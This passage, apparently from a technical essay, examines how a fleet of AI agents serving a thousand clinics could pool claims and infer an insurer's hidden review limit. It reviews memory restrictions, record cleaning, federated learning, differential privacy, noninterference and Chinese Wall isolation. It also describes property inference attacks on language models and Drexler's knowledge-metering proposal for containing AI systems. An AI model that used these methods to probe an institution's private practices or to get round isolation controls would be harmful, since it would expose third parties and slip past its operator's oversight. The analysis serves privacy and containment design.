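Neither clinic's instance may then use the lesson. If every lesson inherits its sources' restrictions in this way, no clinic learns of the insurer's limit unless it discovers the limit alone. Liu's own system has a similar restriction. Its summaries of people and things can combine facts from several audiences without recording where each fact came from, so the system shows them only to the owner.

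The rule stops clinics from learning from each other at all. Liu accepts some of this loss and does not give an item a wider audience merely because several people know it independently. The rule also doesn't restrict the owner. When the company is the only viewer, every record passes the test, so an instance working only for the company could read all 12,000 claims and find the limit.

A restriction on one record can spread widely if it also applies to summaries made from that record. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a deletion system that records every source visible to the model when it wrote a memory, and erases the memory if someone deletes any of those sources. Deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it wrote from four turns at a time. Nearly every request to delete or restrict a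 record would affect a lesson that draws on thousands of claims.

An operator needs a way to make exceptions. In Bhattarai and Vu's proposed design, software outside the model labels information by secrecy level and blocks it from moving to a less protected place. By default, agents can't write to memory shared between users. Sensitive information can move only through an explicit, logged declassification step. A reviewer thinking about patients and clinics would probably approve the rule about referral letters.

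Under this design, the reviewer could apply a separate label to facts about outside organisations. The label would work best for conclusions that somebody has already written down. Until someone infers the $5,000 limit, no single claim deserves the label, which is the usual difficulty with cardinal aggregation.

### Cleaning records before storage

Cleaning is meant to make sharing safe by changing what the instances store. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each interaction before it entered the common memory. The model kept the core task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and removed personal preferences, formatting, special definitions and local ways of working. If it couldn't separate the two, it was to store nothing. The table gives the share of later runs that an earlier user's convention changed, before and after cleaning.

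| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Way of presenting or transforming data | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Way of carrying out the task | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All types | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack, where the memory consisted of conversation. The hospital agent also stored the code it had written to answer each question, and cleaning often left this code unchanged. In one case, a user wanted only the size, not the direction, of a change in a patient's breathing rate. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first reading with the last. The cleaner deleted the user's special request and kept the code. A later user who asked for the ordinary change received 26, although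 the correct answer was −1.

Procedures for carrying out a task were the hardest to remove from the hospital memories. A rounding rule may sit in one function, which a better cleaner could find and delete, but a procedure can determine which tables the code joins, in what order, and how it counts. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling stored material with its user, task and scope, or having the agent write new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old.

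Material that survives cleaning may also reveal a contributing institution's affairs. In one of the invented conventions, a user explains that the total in the hospital's billing summary is twice the contracted amount. If the cleaner deletes this sentence but leaves the multiplication in the code, a reader can still recover the ratio. A better cleaner would also remove the multiplication, since it reflects one hospital's reporting practice and would mislead everyone else.

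An insurer's practice is different because it applies to every clinic that files a claim there. The cleaner is instructed to keep "only content that remains valid and useful across different users", and a fixed review limit, a required referral letter and a slow week in December all meet that standard. The cleaner can work exactly as intended, deleting the patient's name, the doctor's preferred wording and the accountant's habits, and still leave institutional knowledge in the form of the steps that get a claim through this insurer. ShareMem makes a similar distinction, pooling procedures and keeping preferences private.

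Cleaning also leaves information that supports further inferences, because protecting users doesn't require deleting the insurer, the amount or the delay. It may even make the pattern clearer. Yang and colleagues told their cleaner to remove habits such as rounding costs to thousands of dollars and giving dates only by month. If instances copied these habits from one clinic to another, their records would obscure a $5,000 limit and the difference between a nine-day and a thirty-one-day wait. Without these habits, the instances are more likely to record exact amounts and dates that can be compared across clinics.

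An operator could instead tell the cleaner to remove whatever describes the insurer's behaviour. That would remove much of what makes a claims memory worth sharing, but removing only the insurer's name might not be enough. The published results give little indication of how well such a cleaner would work. Yang and colleagues counted how many later answers changed. The fall from 57% to 6% on Slack therefore measures protection for the next user, not how much a reader of the cleaned store could learn about an outside organisation.

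## Federated learning and whose secrets it protects

Partitioning, filtering and cleaning all apply to records that the operator already holds. *Federated learning* instead trains a shared model from updates computed where the data is stored. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed the approach at Google for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. What people type would help train a keyboard's word predictions, but it includes passwords and private messages. A billing company could likewise train a claims model for a thousand clinics while each clinic's claims and patient files stay on its own computers.

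### One round of federated averaging

Each round starts with a server that holds the current weights of the model. It picks a random fraction of the clients, which here are clinics, and sends them all the same weights, w. Each chosen client divides its own data into small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch b:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ measures the model's error on the batch, the gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The client goes through its data a fixed number of times and returns its adjusted weights, wₖ. The server then averages what it receives:

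new w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

The number of examples at client k is nₖ, and n is the total across all clients in the round, so a clinic with more claims has more influence.

Suppose the model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and represents the number of extra days a claim above $5,000 has to wait. Clinic A trains on 10 claims and returns 18, clinic B trains on 30 and returns 22, and clinic C trains on 60 and returns 21. The new weight is 0.1 × 18 + 0.3 × 22 + 0.6 × 21 = 21. A real network would spread such a fact over many weights.

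Averaging works only if the clients start from the same weights, much as Hinton's identical copies do. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of two networks performed badly if they had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

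In the simplest version of the method, every client takes one step using all its data. The server's average of the results equals what it would have computed from the pooled data, because the gradient for the pool is the weighted average of the clients' gradients. The model therefore learns as much about the insurer as it would have if every clinic had sent in its claims. Federated averaging lets clients take many steps before they report back, which reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments. The result is no longer identical to central training, but the training still aims to reduce the error on all the clients' data combined.

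The updates can reveal private data, although they never contain more information than the raw data and usually contain much less. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model with a separate weight for every word. An update computed from all of a user's text changes only the weights for words the user has typed, so anyone who sees the update can list those words. Similarly, a clinic's update to a claims model with a separate weight for every billing code could reveal which procedures the clinic performs.

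### Hiding each update in a sum

*Secure aggregation* lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. It is a form of secure multiparty computation, which uses cryptography to compute a joint result from private inputs. McMahan and colleagues suggested combining secure multiparty computation with federated learning. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so these masks cancel in the sum. The table shows this for the three clinics, after each clinic's update has been multiplied by its share of the claims.

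| Clinic | Weighted update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | +50, +7 | 58.8 |
| B | 6.6 | −50, +30 | −13.4 |
| C | 12.6 | −7, −30 | −24.4 |
| Sum | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

Practical versions use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value on its own looks random. They also need a way to finish the sum if a clinic loses its connection halfway.

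If clinics B and C tell the server their true updates, the server can subtract them from the sum to find clinic A's. The method also doesn't hide the sum, which here is 21 days, the insurer's extra delay for large claims. The server learns this figure as accurately as it would have without the masks.

### Differential privacy and the meaning of ε

Even totals over many people can reveal information about one of them. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe someone who asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people *not named X* have it. Both totals cover many people, but the difference between them reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

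*Differential privacy* limits what such comparisons can reveal by adding randomness to the results. Let x and y be two databases that differ in only one record, and let M be a procedure that produces a partly random result from a database. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11, and with ε = 1, by at most 2.72. If a result has a 10% chance without your record, then at ε = 1 its chance with your record is between 3.7% and 27%. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but less accurate results.

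Dwork and Roth illustrate the idea with a survey about illegal behaviour. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the person flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has broken the law says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of three, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little about the person who gave it. But if a share p of the population has broken the law, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a survey with 40% "yes" answers suggests p is about 30%.

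Nobody can weaken the guarantee by analysing the published result further, whatever other information they have, but repeated releases weaken it because their ε values add up. When training a model, developers usually cap how far one contribution can move the weights, then add random noise in proportion to the cap.

### Sharing skills instead of weights

Most agents run with fixed weights, so recent research has applied federated learning to written skills. In *FederatedSkill*, each client's agent turns its task records into a patch containing new or rewritten skill files, a list of files to delete, a score for the task and a one-sentence explanation. An agent on the server compares the patches and writes a separate library for each client. *P-FedSkill* (2026) also gives each client its own skills, on the grounds that similar skills are not equally useful to everyone.

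*FederatedSkill* tested the system with three clients on 20 families of tasks, such as capacity planning and fraud detection. When all three clients used the same model, the average success rate was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% when each client learned alone. The average gain was 5.8 percentage points with three different models, and 4.8 when the software around the models differed too. The 44.4% increase in the paper's abstract is the largest gain by one model on one family of tasks.

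Some systems that look similar to federated learning do collect the raw records. In *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents on local servers upload their task histories to a more capable model in the cloud, which sends advice back to all of them. The agents' weights never change, but their raw histories leave the local servers.

*FederatedSkill* also measured how much sensitive information the patches revealed. A language model marked 1,123 sensitive items in the task records. The patches revealed 5.1% of them and the updates that the server sent back revealed 0.09%, compared with 52% for an ordinary summary of the same records. The researchers also planted six invented secrets, including a person's name and a confidential project code, in nine task records, and none appeared in the resulting patches.

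These results are encouraging for the contributing clients, but there were only three of them and, according to the paper, the system has no formal guarantee such as differential privacy. The server also keeps information about each client that the audit didn't count as a leak, namely a table of which kinds of task the client's agent handles reliably and a running file on the agent's typical failures.

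The audit gives an observed institution little reassurance. It excluded terms that the marking model considered necessary for the task, and much of the remaining leakage came from constants. Patches revealed 12.1% of the items labelled "magic number", meaning a fixed value that a task depends on. An insurer's $5,000 limit would probably be either excluded as necessary or labelled a magic number.

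### One patient, or all the patients of a clinic

A claim of differential privacy means little until the developer says what counts as one record. Dwork and Roth give the example of a social network, where the protected unit could be a single friendship or a person with all their friendships. In a claims system, it could be one claim, one patient or one clinic. A guarantee for patients protects each patient from the consequences of having their data in the pool. It protects the clinic's own secrets much less, such as its share of patients with HIV or how often its paperwork has mistakes, because these depend on many patients at once.

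Under this definition, the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. If you replace the records of k people one at a time, each change multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). A procedure with guarantee ε for one person therefore has guarantee kε for a group of k. For a family of four at ε = 1, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. For a clinic with 2,000 patients, it is e²⁰⁰⁰, a number with 869 digits. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the clinic's bound rules out practically nothing.

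Dwork and Roth think the guarantee should weaken for larger groups. If researchers replaced all the cancer patients in a survey with healthy teenagers, the share of respondents who regularly run three miles should change.

A clinic's secrets may stay safe even without a useful formal guarantee. Suppose the operator publishes the fleet-wide number of patients who had a claim refused, with just enough noise to protect each patient at ε = 1. Someone who already knows the exact figures for the other 999 clinics could subtract them and find the last clinic's figure to within a patient or two. Without those figures, they would learn very little about the clinic, because their uncertainty about the other clinics' combined total would be far larger than the clinic's own figure. The formal guarantee covers even the best-informed reader, but experiments are needed to measure what a realistic reader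 could learn.

### Recovering facts about a whole training set

In a *property inference* attack, someone uses a trained model to estimate a fact about its training set as a whole. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested such attacks on language models. They argue that even if no individual record leaks, a hospital might want to hide how many of its patients have HIV, and a company might want to hide that most of its customers have low incomes.

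The researchers fine-tuned three open models on sets of 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They then tried to recover that share in three ways. First, they asked the model for it. Second, they prompted the model with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collected 2,000 generated texts for each prompt, and had GPT-4o label the patients' gender. The third method required similar data of their own, which they used to train dozens of practice models on sets with known shares. From these they learned how the share affects the frequency of words such as "his" and "female", and applied the pattern to the target model.

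The table gives the average error for Llama 3, in percentage points, across the three shares. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3.

| Method | Model trained on whole conversations | Model trained only on the doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Counting genders in generated texts | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Comparing word frequencies with practice models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

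Asking the model was hardly better than guessing, so an operator who did so could wrongly conclude that it had no such knowledge. Counting worked very well when the model had learned to write the patients' side of the conversation, and 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below two percentage points. The same method was off by only 0.6 points for mental disorders, which made up 5.1% of conversations, but by 4.6 points for childbirth, which made up 10.6%.

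These models are small and old, and the researchers trained each of them centrally on one dataset. Federated learning could make a similar attack on a single clinic possible, because each clinic returns the weights of a model it has just trained on its own data alone. The server's operator could try to estimate the clinic's mix of patients from those weights, although one round of training might leave a much weaker trace than full fine-tuning. With secure aggregation, the operator can examine only the combined model, which reflects the patients of all the clinics together.

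Differential privacy for individuals is not designed to stop property inference. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that it gives limited protection, as its definition would suggest, since adding or removing one patient barely changes the share of women among 6,500. The paper also cites Suri and Evans, who showed that rebalancing the training data is an effective defence. If a developer trains on equal numbers of men and women, the model cannot reveal the original share, but this requires the original data and a new training run.

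The 2026 paper tests a defence that works on a finished model. The developer picks a false target, such as 50% female patients, and trains the model further to generate texts that match it. On prompts not used in this extra training, the average error of the counting attack rose from 4.2 points to 7.6 with one training method and 11.7 with another. The protection was incomplete because the frequency of the word "her" still followed the true share of female patients closely.

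To use this defence, the developer has to know which fact to hide and accept model output that contradicts it. That may be acceptable for the patients' gender. In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues observe that confidential properties are often largely unrelated to a model's purpose, so hiding them need not make it less useful. An insurer's review limit is different, because a claims model that got the limit wrong would predict claims less accurately.

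### What it costs to protect a whole clinic

A developer can protect a contributing institution by treating all its data as one record. The databases x and y then differ in everything that one clinic contributed, so the guarantee covers its patients, its error rate and its mix of treatments. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how many clinics take part.

Suppose the operator wants to publish the average time the insurer takes to pay. Each of K clinics reports its own average, capped between 0 and 40 days, so replacing one clinic's report can move the overall average by at most Δ = 40/K days. The Laplace mechanism, a basic technique of differential privacy, adds noise z with probability density proportional to e^(−|z|/b). A shift of Δ changes this density by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), so setting b = Δ/ε satisfies the definition. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b.

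The table compares this noise at ε = 1 with the ordinary statistical error in the average. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of payment times, with 12 claims from each clinic.

| Clinics | Ordinary statistical error | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 days | 5.7 days |
| 100 | 0.49 days | 0.57 days |
| 1,000 | 0.16 days | 0.06 days |

The noise makes the published average nearly useless with ten clinics but hardly matters with a thousand. Each clinic has less influence on the average as more join, so the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of clinics, while the ordinary error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Protecting single claims would need only a twelfth of this noise, so an operator with ten customers might be tempted to offer that weaker guarantee and describe it in the same words as the stronger one.

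Training a model privately takes more noise than publishing one average, because each round reveals something new. If 100 rounds share a total ε of 1 and their privacy losses are simply added, each round gets 0.01 and needs 100 times as much noise as it would with the full ε. Dwork and Roth give more careful ways to add up the losses, which reduce the noise needed, but a federation of a few hospitals would still struggle to train an accurate model with a strong guarantee for each hospital.

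### Why the guarantee lets the insurer's limit through

The insurer contributes no records, so it has none to withdraw, and removing one of the thousand clinics would widen the expected gap around the insurer's limit only from $1.667 to $1.668. Differential privacy is designed to hide only results that depend heavily on one contributor, so it doesn't hide the estimate of the limit. This is a deduction from the definition of differential privacy, and no experiment cited here tested it on an insurer.

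A calculation shows how little the strongest of these protections would help. Suppose the operator assumes that the limit is one of the 19 multiples of $500 between $500 and $9,500. Each clinic counts how many of its 12 claims contradict each candidate, either because the insurer approved a claim above it or because it refused one below it. The clinics send only these counts, and secure aggregation adds them up, so the server never sees a claim or even one clinic's counts. The server then chooses a candidate at random, giving a candidate with c contradictions a probability proportional to:

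e^(−εc/(2 × 12))

This is the exponential mechanism, another standard technique. The 12 appears because replacing one clinic can change a count by at most 12. The published choice is ε-differentially private for whole clinics.

With a thousand clinics, the true limit has no contradictions, and its nearest rivals, $4,500 and $5,500, have about 600 each. At ε = 1, each rival is e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times less likely to be chosen than the true limit, so the server will publish the true limit almost every time, even though every clinic has a formal guarantee about its own data. With 100 clinics it would be right about 85% of the time, and with ten only about 14%. Without the privacy mechanism, the 120 claims from ten clinics would identify the limit more than 99% of the time. Noise added to protect the clinics can therefore also hide the insurer's limit, but only while the fleet is small.

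Dwork's best-known example, from *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011), is a smoker named Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so she is "harmed by the finding" and not by taking part. The finding may also help her by persuading her to stop smoking. A definition that forbade all such effects would forbid medical research, so differential privacy covers only the harm that comes from Mary's participation.

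Like Mary, the insurer would be harmed by the finding about its limit whichever clinics took part. But the smoking study reached a general conclusion about smokers, and Mary was one of millions. The clinics' finding is about a single named insurer, whose behaviour is described in every record in the pool. A similarly general finding would be that insurers often send large claims for manual review.

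A developer could reach that kind of conclusion while protecting insurers by treating all the records about one insurer as a single record. Suppose the fleet deals with fifty insurers whose limits lie between $0 and $10,000. Replacing one insurer moves the average limit by at most $200, so at ε = 1 the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of about $283. The operator could publish a useful estimate of the average, and nobody could work out much about any one insurer's limit from it. The operator would need to know which insurer each record concerns, and would have to keep the underlying records and any unprotected results away from the instances. A clinic would then no longer learn from the fleet which of its claims its own insurer will review.

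## What isolating each instance prevents

Noise can hide one insurer's limit inside an average over fifty insurers. An operator can also keep that limit from spreading through the fleet by using *per-instance isolation*, a design in which nothing one instance observes can affect another. A design can look isolated and still have a gap, so the most useful definition is a test. The operator runs the fleet twice, changing one observation between runs, and records what every instance does. For example, the instance at clinic A might see an approval in the second run where it saw a refusal in the first. If any other instance behaves differently, the fleet isn't isolated.

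### A test for isolation

The test comes from computer security, where Goguen and Meseguer defined *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They modelled a computer system as a machine that changes state when users enter commands and shows each user some output. A group of users does not interfere with other users if nothing it does affects what they can see.

To state this for a fleet, let h be a history, meaning the list of all inputs in the order they arrived, each marked with the instance that received it. Let out_B(h) be what instance B does after that history, and let purge_A(h) be the same history without any of instance A's inputs. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible history:

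out_B(h) = out_B(purge_A(h))

Suppose clinic A's instance files a claim for a knee scan and is refused, and clinic B's instance then prepares a similar claim. The purged history omits A's claim and the refusal, leaving only B's request. If B's instance attaches a referral letter given the full history but not given the purged one, A has interfered with B, regardless of how the information reached B's instance.

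The formula deletes A's inputs, but it also covers changes to them. If two histories differ only in A's inputs, deleting those inputs leaves the same shorter history. B must behave the same after each full history as after the shorter one, so it must behave the same after both full histories.

If no other instance interferes with B, we can delete the other 999 clinics' inputs one by one without changing what B does, so B behaves as if it were the only instance. Under secure isolation, as *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) describes it, what each user of a shared system sees should be indistinguishable from what a machine reserved for that user could show.

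Isolation can hide an insurer's habits when differential privacy can't. A differential privacy guarantee of ε for one clinic weakens to 999ε for 999 clinics, which barely limits what can be learned. Isolation corresponds to an ε of 0, which stays 0 for any number of clinics. So Clinic B's instance learns nothing about the insurer from the other clinics, although B's own claims still reveal a little.

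Goguen and Meseguer assumed a machine whose current state and command determine its next state and output exactly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester has to use the same random numbers in both runs or compare how often each behaviour occurs over many runs. Comparing frequencies can miss a small effect.

Nobody can try every possible history either. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that replaces this impossible task with three checks on single steps. Suppose each clinic has its own section of the memory, and two states of the system "look the same to B" if B's section has the same contents in both. The designer must then show that:

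- in any two states that look the same to B, B produces the same output;
- if the same input arrives in two states that look the same to B, the resulting states also look the same to B;
- an input to any other clinic's instance leaves the state looking the same to B.

Together these conditions ensure that the full history and the purged one look the same to B at every step. The memory service MemClaw had a fault that let an agent fetch another agent's record by its identifier. This violates the condition on outputs, because the answer depended on something outside the agent's own section.

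Rushby preferred noninterference to definitions based on access rules, which describe a mechanism but give no guidance when it proves inadequate. He added that a system can easily follow the letter of an access rule and still be obviously insecure. An ownership filter on the fleet's memory has this weakness, because it can work correctly and still let clinic B's instance read a rule derived from clinic A's refusals. If clinic B's instance acts on that rule, the fleet fails the noninterference test.

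### Isolation by task, by instance and by customer

An operator can apply the test between tasks, between instances or between customers. Under isolation by task, nothing from one task affects any other, even when the same instance performs both. Isolation by instance lets an instance remember its own earlier tasks. Isolation by customer lets all the instances that work for one customer, such as a clinic, share what they learn, but nothing passes from one customer to another. The table shows how five designs fare.

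| Design | By task | By instance | By customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task starts afresh, with no stored memory | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Each clinic has one instance, which keeps private notes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A clinic's three instances share a memory | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| One instance serves several clinics in turn and keeps notes | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| All instances share a memory | Fail | Fail | Fail |

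A system that isolates every task also isolates its instances and its customers. Isolating only the instances doesn't always isolate customers, because a single instance can carry notes from one clinic to the next.

Commercial products also separate memories in other ways. Liu lists frameworks that divide memory by user, agent, session or namespace (a named section of a store), and notes that one user can belong to several audiences. A user label doesn't distinguish what she said in private from what she said in a group. In the claims example, a billing clerk might work for two clinics through one account. If the system labels memories only by user, her notes about clinic A can come up while she is working for clinic B. No other user sees the notes, so a test for leaks between users would not detect this leak between customers.

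### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms had to solve a similar problem for human staff. An analyst who advises an oil company learns its confidential plans and shouldn't then advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned the industry's practice into a formal model. At the time, the London Stock Exchange's rules on such walls had the force of law.

In the model, each confidential file concerns one company. All the files about a company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict-of-interest class*. An analyst may open a file if she has already opened one about the same company, or if she has opened nothing in that file's class. A new analyst can open any file first. If sheks opens one of Oil Company A's, she may still open Bank A's files but may not open Oil Company B's. The computer has to record every file each person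 opens.

Information can leak between competitors even when each analyst reads only what she is allowed to. Suppose one analyst can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and a colleague can read about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, her colleague can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore allow someone to write to a company's files only if she can't read confidential information about any other company, so an analyst who has read two companies' confidential files can't write to either.

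The model requires at least as many analysts as the largest class has companies, so five competing car makers need five analysts. This is expensive for a bank, but an operator can easily start a thousand instances for a thousand competing clinics. If all the clinics are in one class, no instance may see more than one clinic's records, and the wall gives the same separation as isolation by customer.

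But clinics in different towns hardly compete. If the thousand clinics are spread evenly over 200 towns and each town is its own class, one instance may read the records of one clinic in each town. That gives it 2,400 claims a year and an expected gap of $8.33 around the insurer's limit. The rule on writing would stop it from filing claims for those clinics or adding to their files, but it could still report the limit to the operator's staff.

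The operator could instead sort the records by insurer and treat the insurers as the competing companies. An instance that had read about one insurer could then never compare it with another, but it could read all 12,000 claims to that one, which would leave the limit exposed. In a 1992 analysis of the policy, Sandhu described its objective as preventing conflicts of interest for individual consultants, and reading a lot about one company creates no such conflict.

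Brewer and Nash also exempted *sanitised* information, which disguises the company it came from, so that analysts could make general comparisons. They recognised that sanitising requires enough data to stop a reader from working out the source, and assumed that firms could do it. A rule derived from hundreds of clinics' refusals would probably count as sanitised because it identifies no clinic, and would then pass through the wall even though it names the insurer.

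The model applies to a person rather than to each program she uses, because otherwise she could read one company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. A fleet's operator could use the same loophole by collecting the answers of a thousand instances, even if each instance obeyed the wall between competitors.

### Drexler's proposal to limit teaching and restart each task

A Chinese Wall has to account for the files a person has already read, because people, unlike software, can't be returned to an earlier state. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), written four years before his report on pooled experience, bases a safety proposal partly on this difference. Drexler imagined a time when AI systems can rapidly build better AI systems, nobody can tell what those systems know, and commercial pressure ensures that people use them anyway. He was worried about a system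 with broad knowledge of the world and long-range plans for acting on it. Since a specific plan requires specific knowledge, he proposed controlling knowledge at each point where it enters.

Developers would begin by having an AI system build the smallest system that can still learn well, as measured by minimum description length (MDL), or how compactly the whole system can be described. Vocabulary and facts take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest learner would leave them out. Infants show that this is possible, since they can learn any language without knowing a word of one at birth. A learner also can't deduce the missing facts without evidence. General principles of language don't determine whether the words should be Chinese or English, and an insurer's $5,000 limit could just as easily have been $4,000.

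In the next step, *knowledge metering*, developers control and check everything they teach this nearly empty learner. They train separate copies as specialists, such as a theorem prover or a designer of aircraft parts. A second round of compression can then remove whatever each specialist doesn't need, including its ability to learn.

A system also gets information from the tasks themselves. Drexler observed that tasks in some fields contain significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, as claims do about an insurer's staffing. He therefore proposed saving the state of the finished specialist system and starting every task from that copy, so that nothing the system picks up during one task carries over to the next. A system that always starts from the same state also behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

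In the notation for shared state, metering limits what developers put into the model f, and restarting keeps S' = S after every task. Drexler's full proposal therefore isolates tasks from one another and strictly controls training.

Drexler was careful not to overstate what this achieves. A designer has to consider what a system can infer as well as what developers taught it. The limits of inference are sometimes clear, but he wrote that the extent of inference from informal knowledge of the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". The limits are easier to judge for a theorem prover that has seen only mathematics than for a system that handles insurance claims. The claims system needs billing codes, policy terms and enough English to understand a refusal letter, and a capable model may infer a good deal from these about how an insurance office works. If the published terms mention that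 "some claims require individual review", they already reveal that there are reviewers, and the model may infer that the reviewers handle the larger claims.

Drexler also described a looser variant in which compact products of earlier tasks carry over, such as theorems, digital circuits or mechanical designs. In his example of an engineering system, some specialists discuss requirements with users while others propose designs and test them in simulation. A curator program stores short, general versions of the designs that are new and good enough. Drexler compared this catalogue to a growing set of provisional if-then rules. Later tasks can use it without needing the conversations with users.

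Rushby's 1992 report gives a way to specify such an arrangement, which he called *channel control*. His standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The message text must go through the encryption unit, but the address bypasses it because the network has to read the address. No information may cross the device by any other path. Applied to Drexler's catalogue, the policy would let a task affect a later task only if the curator has acted in between. Rushby noted that deciding what the components in the channel must do is a separate problem. A curator that approved everything would satisfy the policy and let all the information through.

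The looser variant suits engineering, where physics determines whether a circuit works no matter who ordered it, better than it suits claims. A claim succeeds because a particular insurer accepts it, so a catalogue of successful claims would gradually become a list of that insurer's requirements. The rule "if the claim is for a scan, attach a referral letter" is short and relevant to the task, but it is also knowledge about the institution. To keep such rules out, the curator would have to reject some of the most useful things the fleet has learned.

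Drexler acknowledged that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because someone could combine narrow specialists into a system with broad and effectively unlimited abilities. His 2019 report presented pooled experience as the natural way to develop task-focused agents, which suggests he didn't think every narrow system had to start each task afresh.

### What isolation blocks

Isolation by customer limits each clinic's instances to that clinic's own claims, so they lose the precision that pooling adds. From a year of ordinary filing, they can narrow the insurer's limit only to a range of about $1,500, and they can't tell small changes in a rate from chance variation. Audits and other rare events remain hard to explain, because no instance can compare the few clinics that had one.

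Isolation also hides links between organisations that different customers deal with. Suppose two insurers send large claims to the same outside review company. Whenever that company falls behind, both insurers take longer to pay, so the matching delays are a clue to the connection. An instance can notice this only if it sees payments from both insurers. Fifty insurers form 1,225 possible pairs, and a clinic that deals with three insurers can compare only three. If it files about one claim a month with each, it will have little to compare in any week. A thousand clinics with different combinations of insurers could together cover most or all of the pairs, with many claims every week.

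Isolation by task prevents even more inference. An instance that sees one claim of random size can narrow a $5,000 limit only to a range of $7,500 on average, and it loses that estimate when it restarts. It can't estimate a rate or compare two insurers because it never has more than one case at a time. These results follow from the definition of isolation and the earlier arithmetic, and they hold only if the task contains no other records.

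### Knowledge that does not depend on other instances

The weights are the same in both runs of the isolation test, so a system passes regardless of what its weights contain. If the model's training data included a web page where billing clerks discussed the insurer's $5,000 limit, every isolated instance may know the limit before it files a claim. The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* showed that a model can also learn facts that no training document states.

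General knowledge in the weights also helps an isolated instance learn faster, for example if it assumes that an insurer will choose a round number as its limit. Drexler's empty learner would lack such assumptions unless someone taught them to it. Today's language models start with general knowledge because developers train them on enormous collections of text before anyone chooses a narrow task. Restarting such a model removes what it learned on the job but not this general knowledge.

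Even when instances are isolated by customer, one that serves the same customer for a long time can take the place of a fleet. Agents keep preferences, conversation histories and patterns of work to improve, and Bhattarai and Vu observe that most agentic systems therefore accumulate knowledge about users and organisational processes. A hospital group that files 12,000 claims a year with one insurer has as many records as the thousand clinics combined. If the sizes of its claims vary as widely, one instance can locate the limit just as precisely, although it has no other customer for comparison. It will also learn how the hospital works, including who approves exceptions and when the finance office falls behind.

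If the hospital divides its claims equally among 50 instances with separate memories, each handles 240 claims and has an expected gap of $83. Restarting every instance after each task would stop claims from accumulating in memory at all. But a claims system usually needs access to the customer's billing records, and an instance that can search the whole archive at the start of a task can read 12,000 past claims without remembering any of them. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit each task to the records it needs.

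An instance that can choose its own tests doesn't need a fleet or an archive. Goguen and Meseguer excluded from their model any inference, logical or statistical, from information that a user is allowed to see. The halving search, which can locate the limit with about a dozen questions, is an inference of this kind. If the insurer's online form returns answers immediately, the search fits into one task, so isolating tasks or instances can't interrupt it. If each answer takes nine days, isolating tasks does interrupt the search, unless the next task includes the earlier answers.

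An operator can limit this kind of search by restricting the questions the instance can ask. If it could ask only three questions per task, halving would reduce the range only to $1,250. The operator could also let the instance ask only about treatments that a doctor has ordered, at their real price.

### Sharing that happens later or outside the system

The isolation test must cover the whole life of the system, including updates, because a fleet that passes in March can fail in June. If the operator trains a new model on everyone's logs in May, what clinic A's instance observed in March can change what clinic B's instance does in June. If a company retrains on pooled logs every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding agent, isolating the running instances delays sharing by only a few hours.

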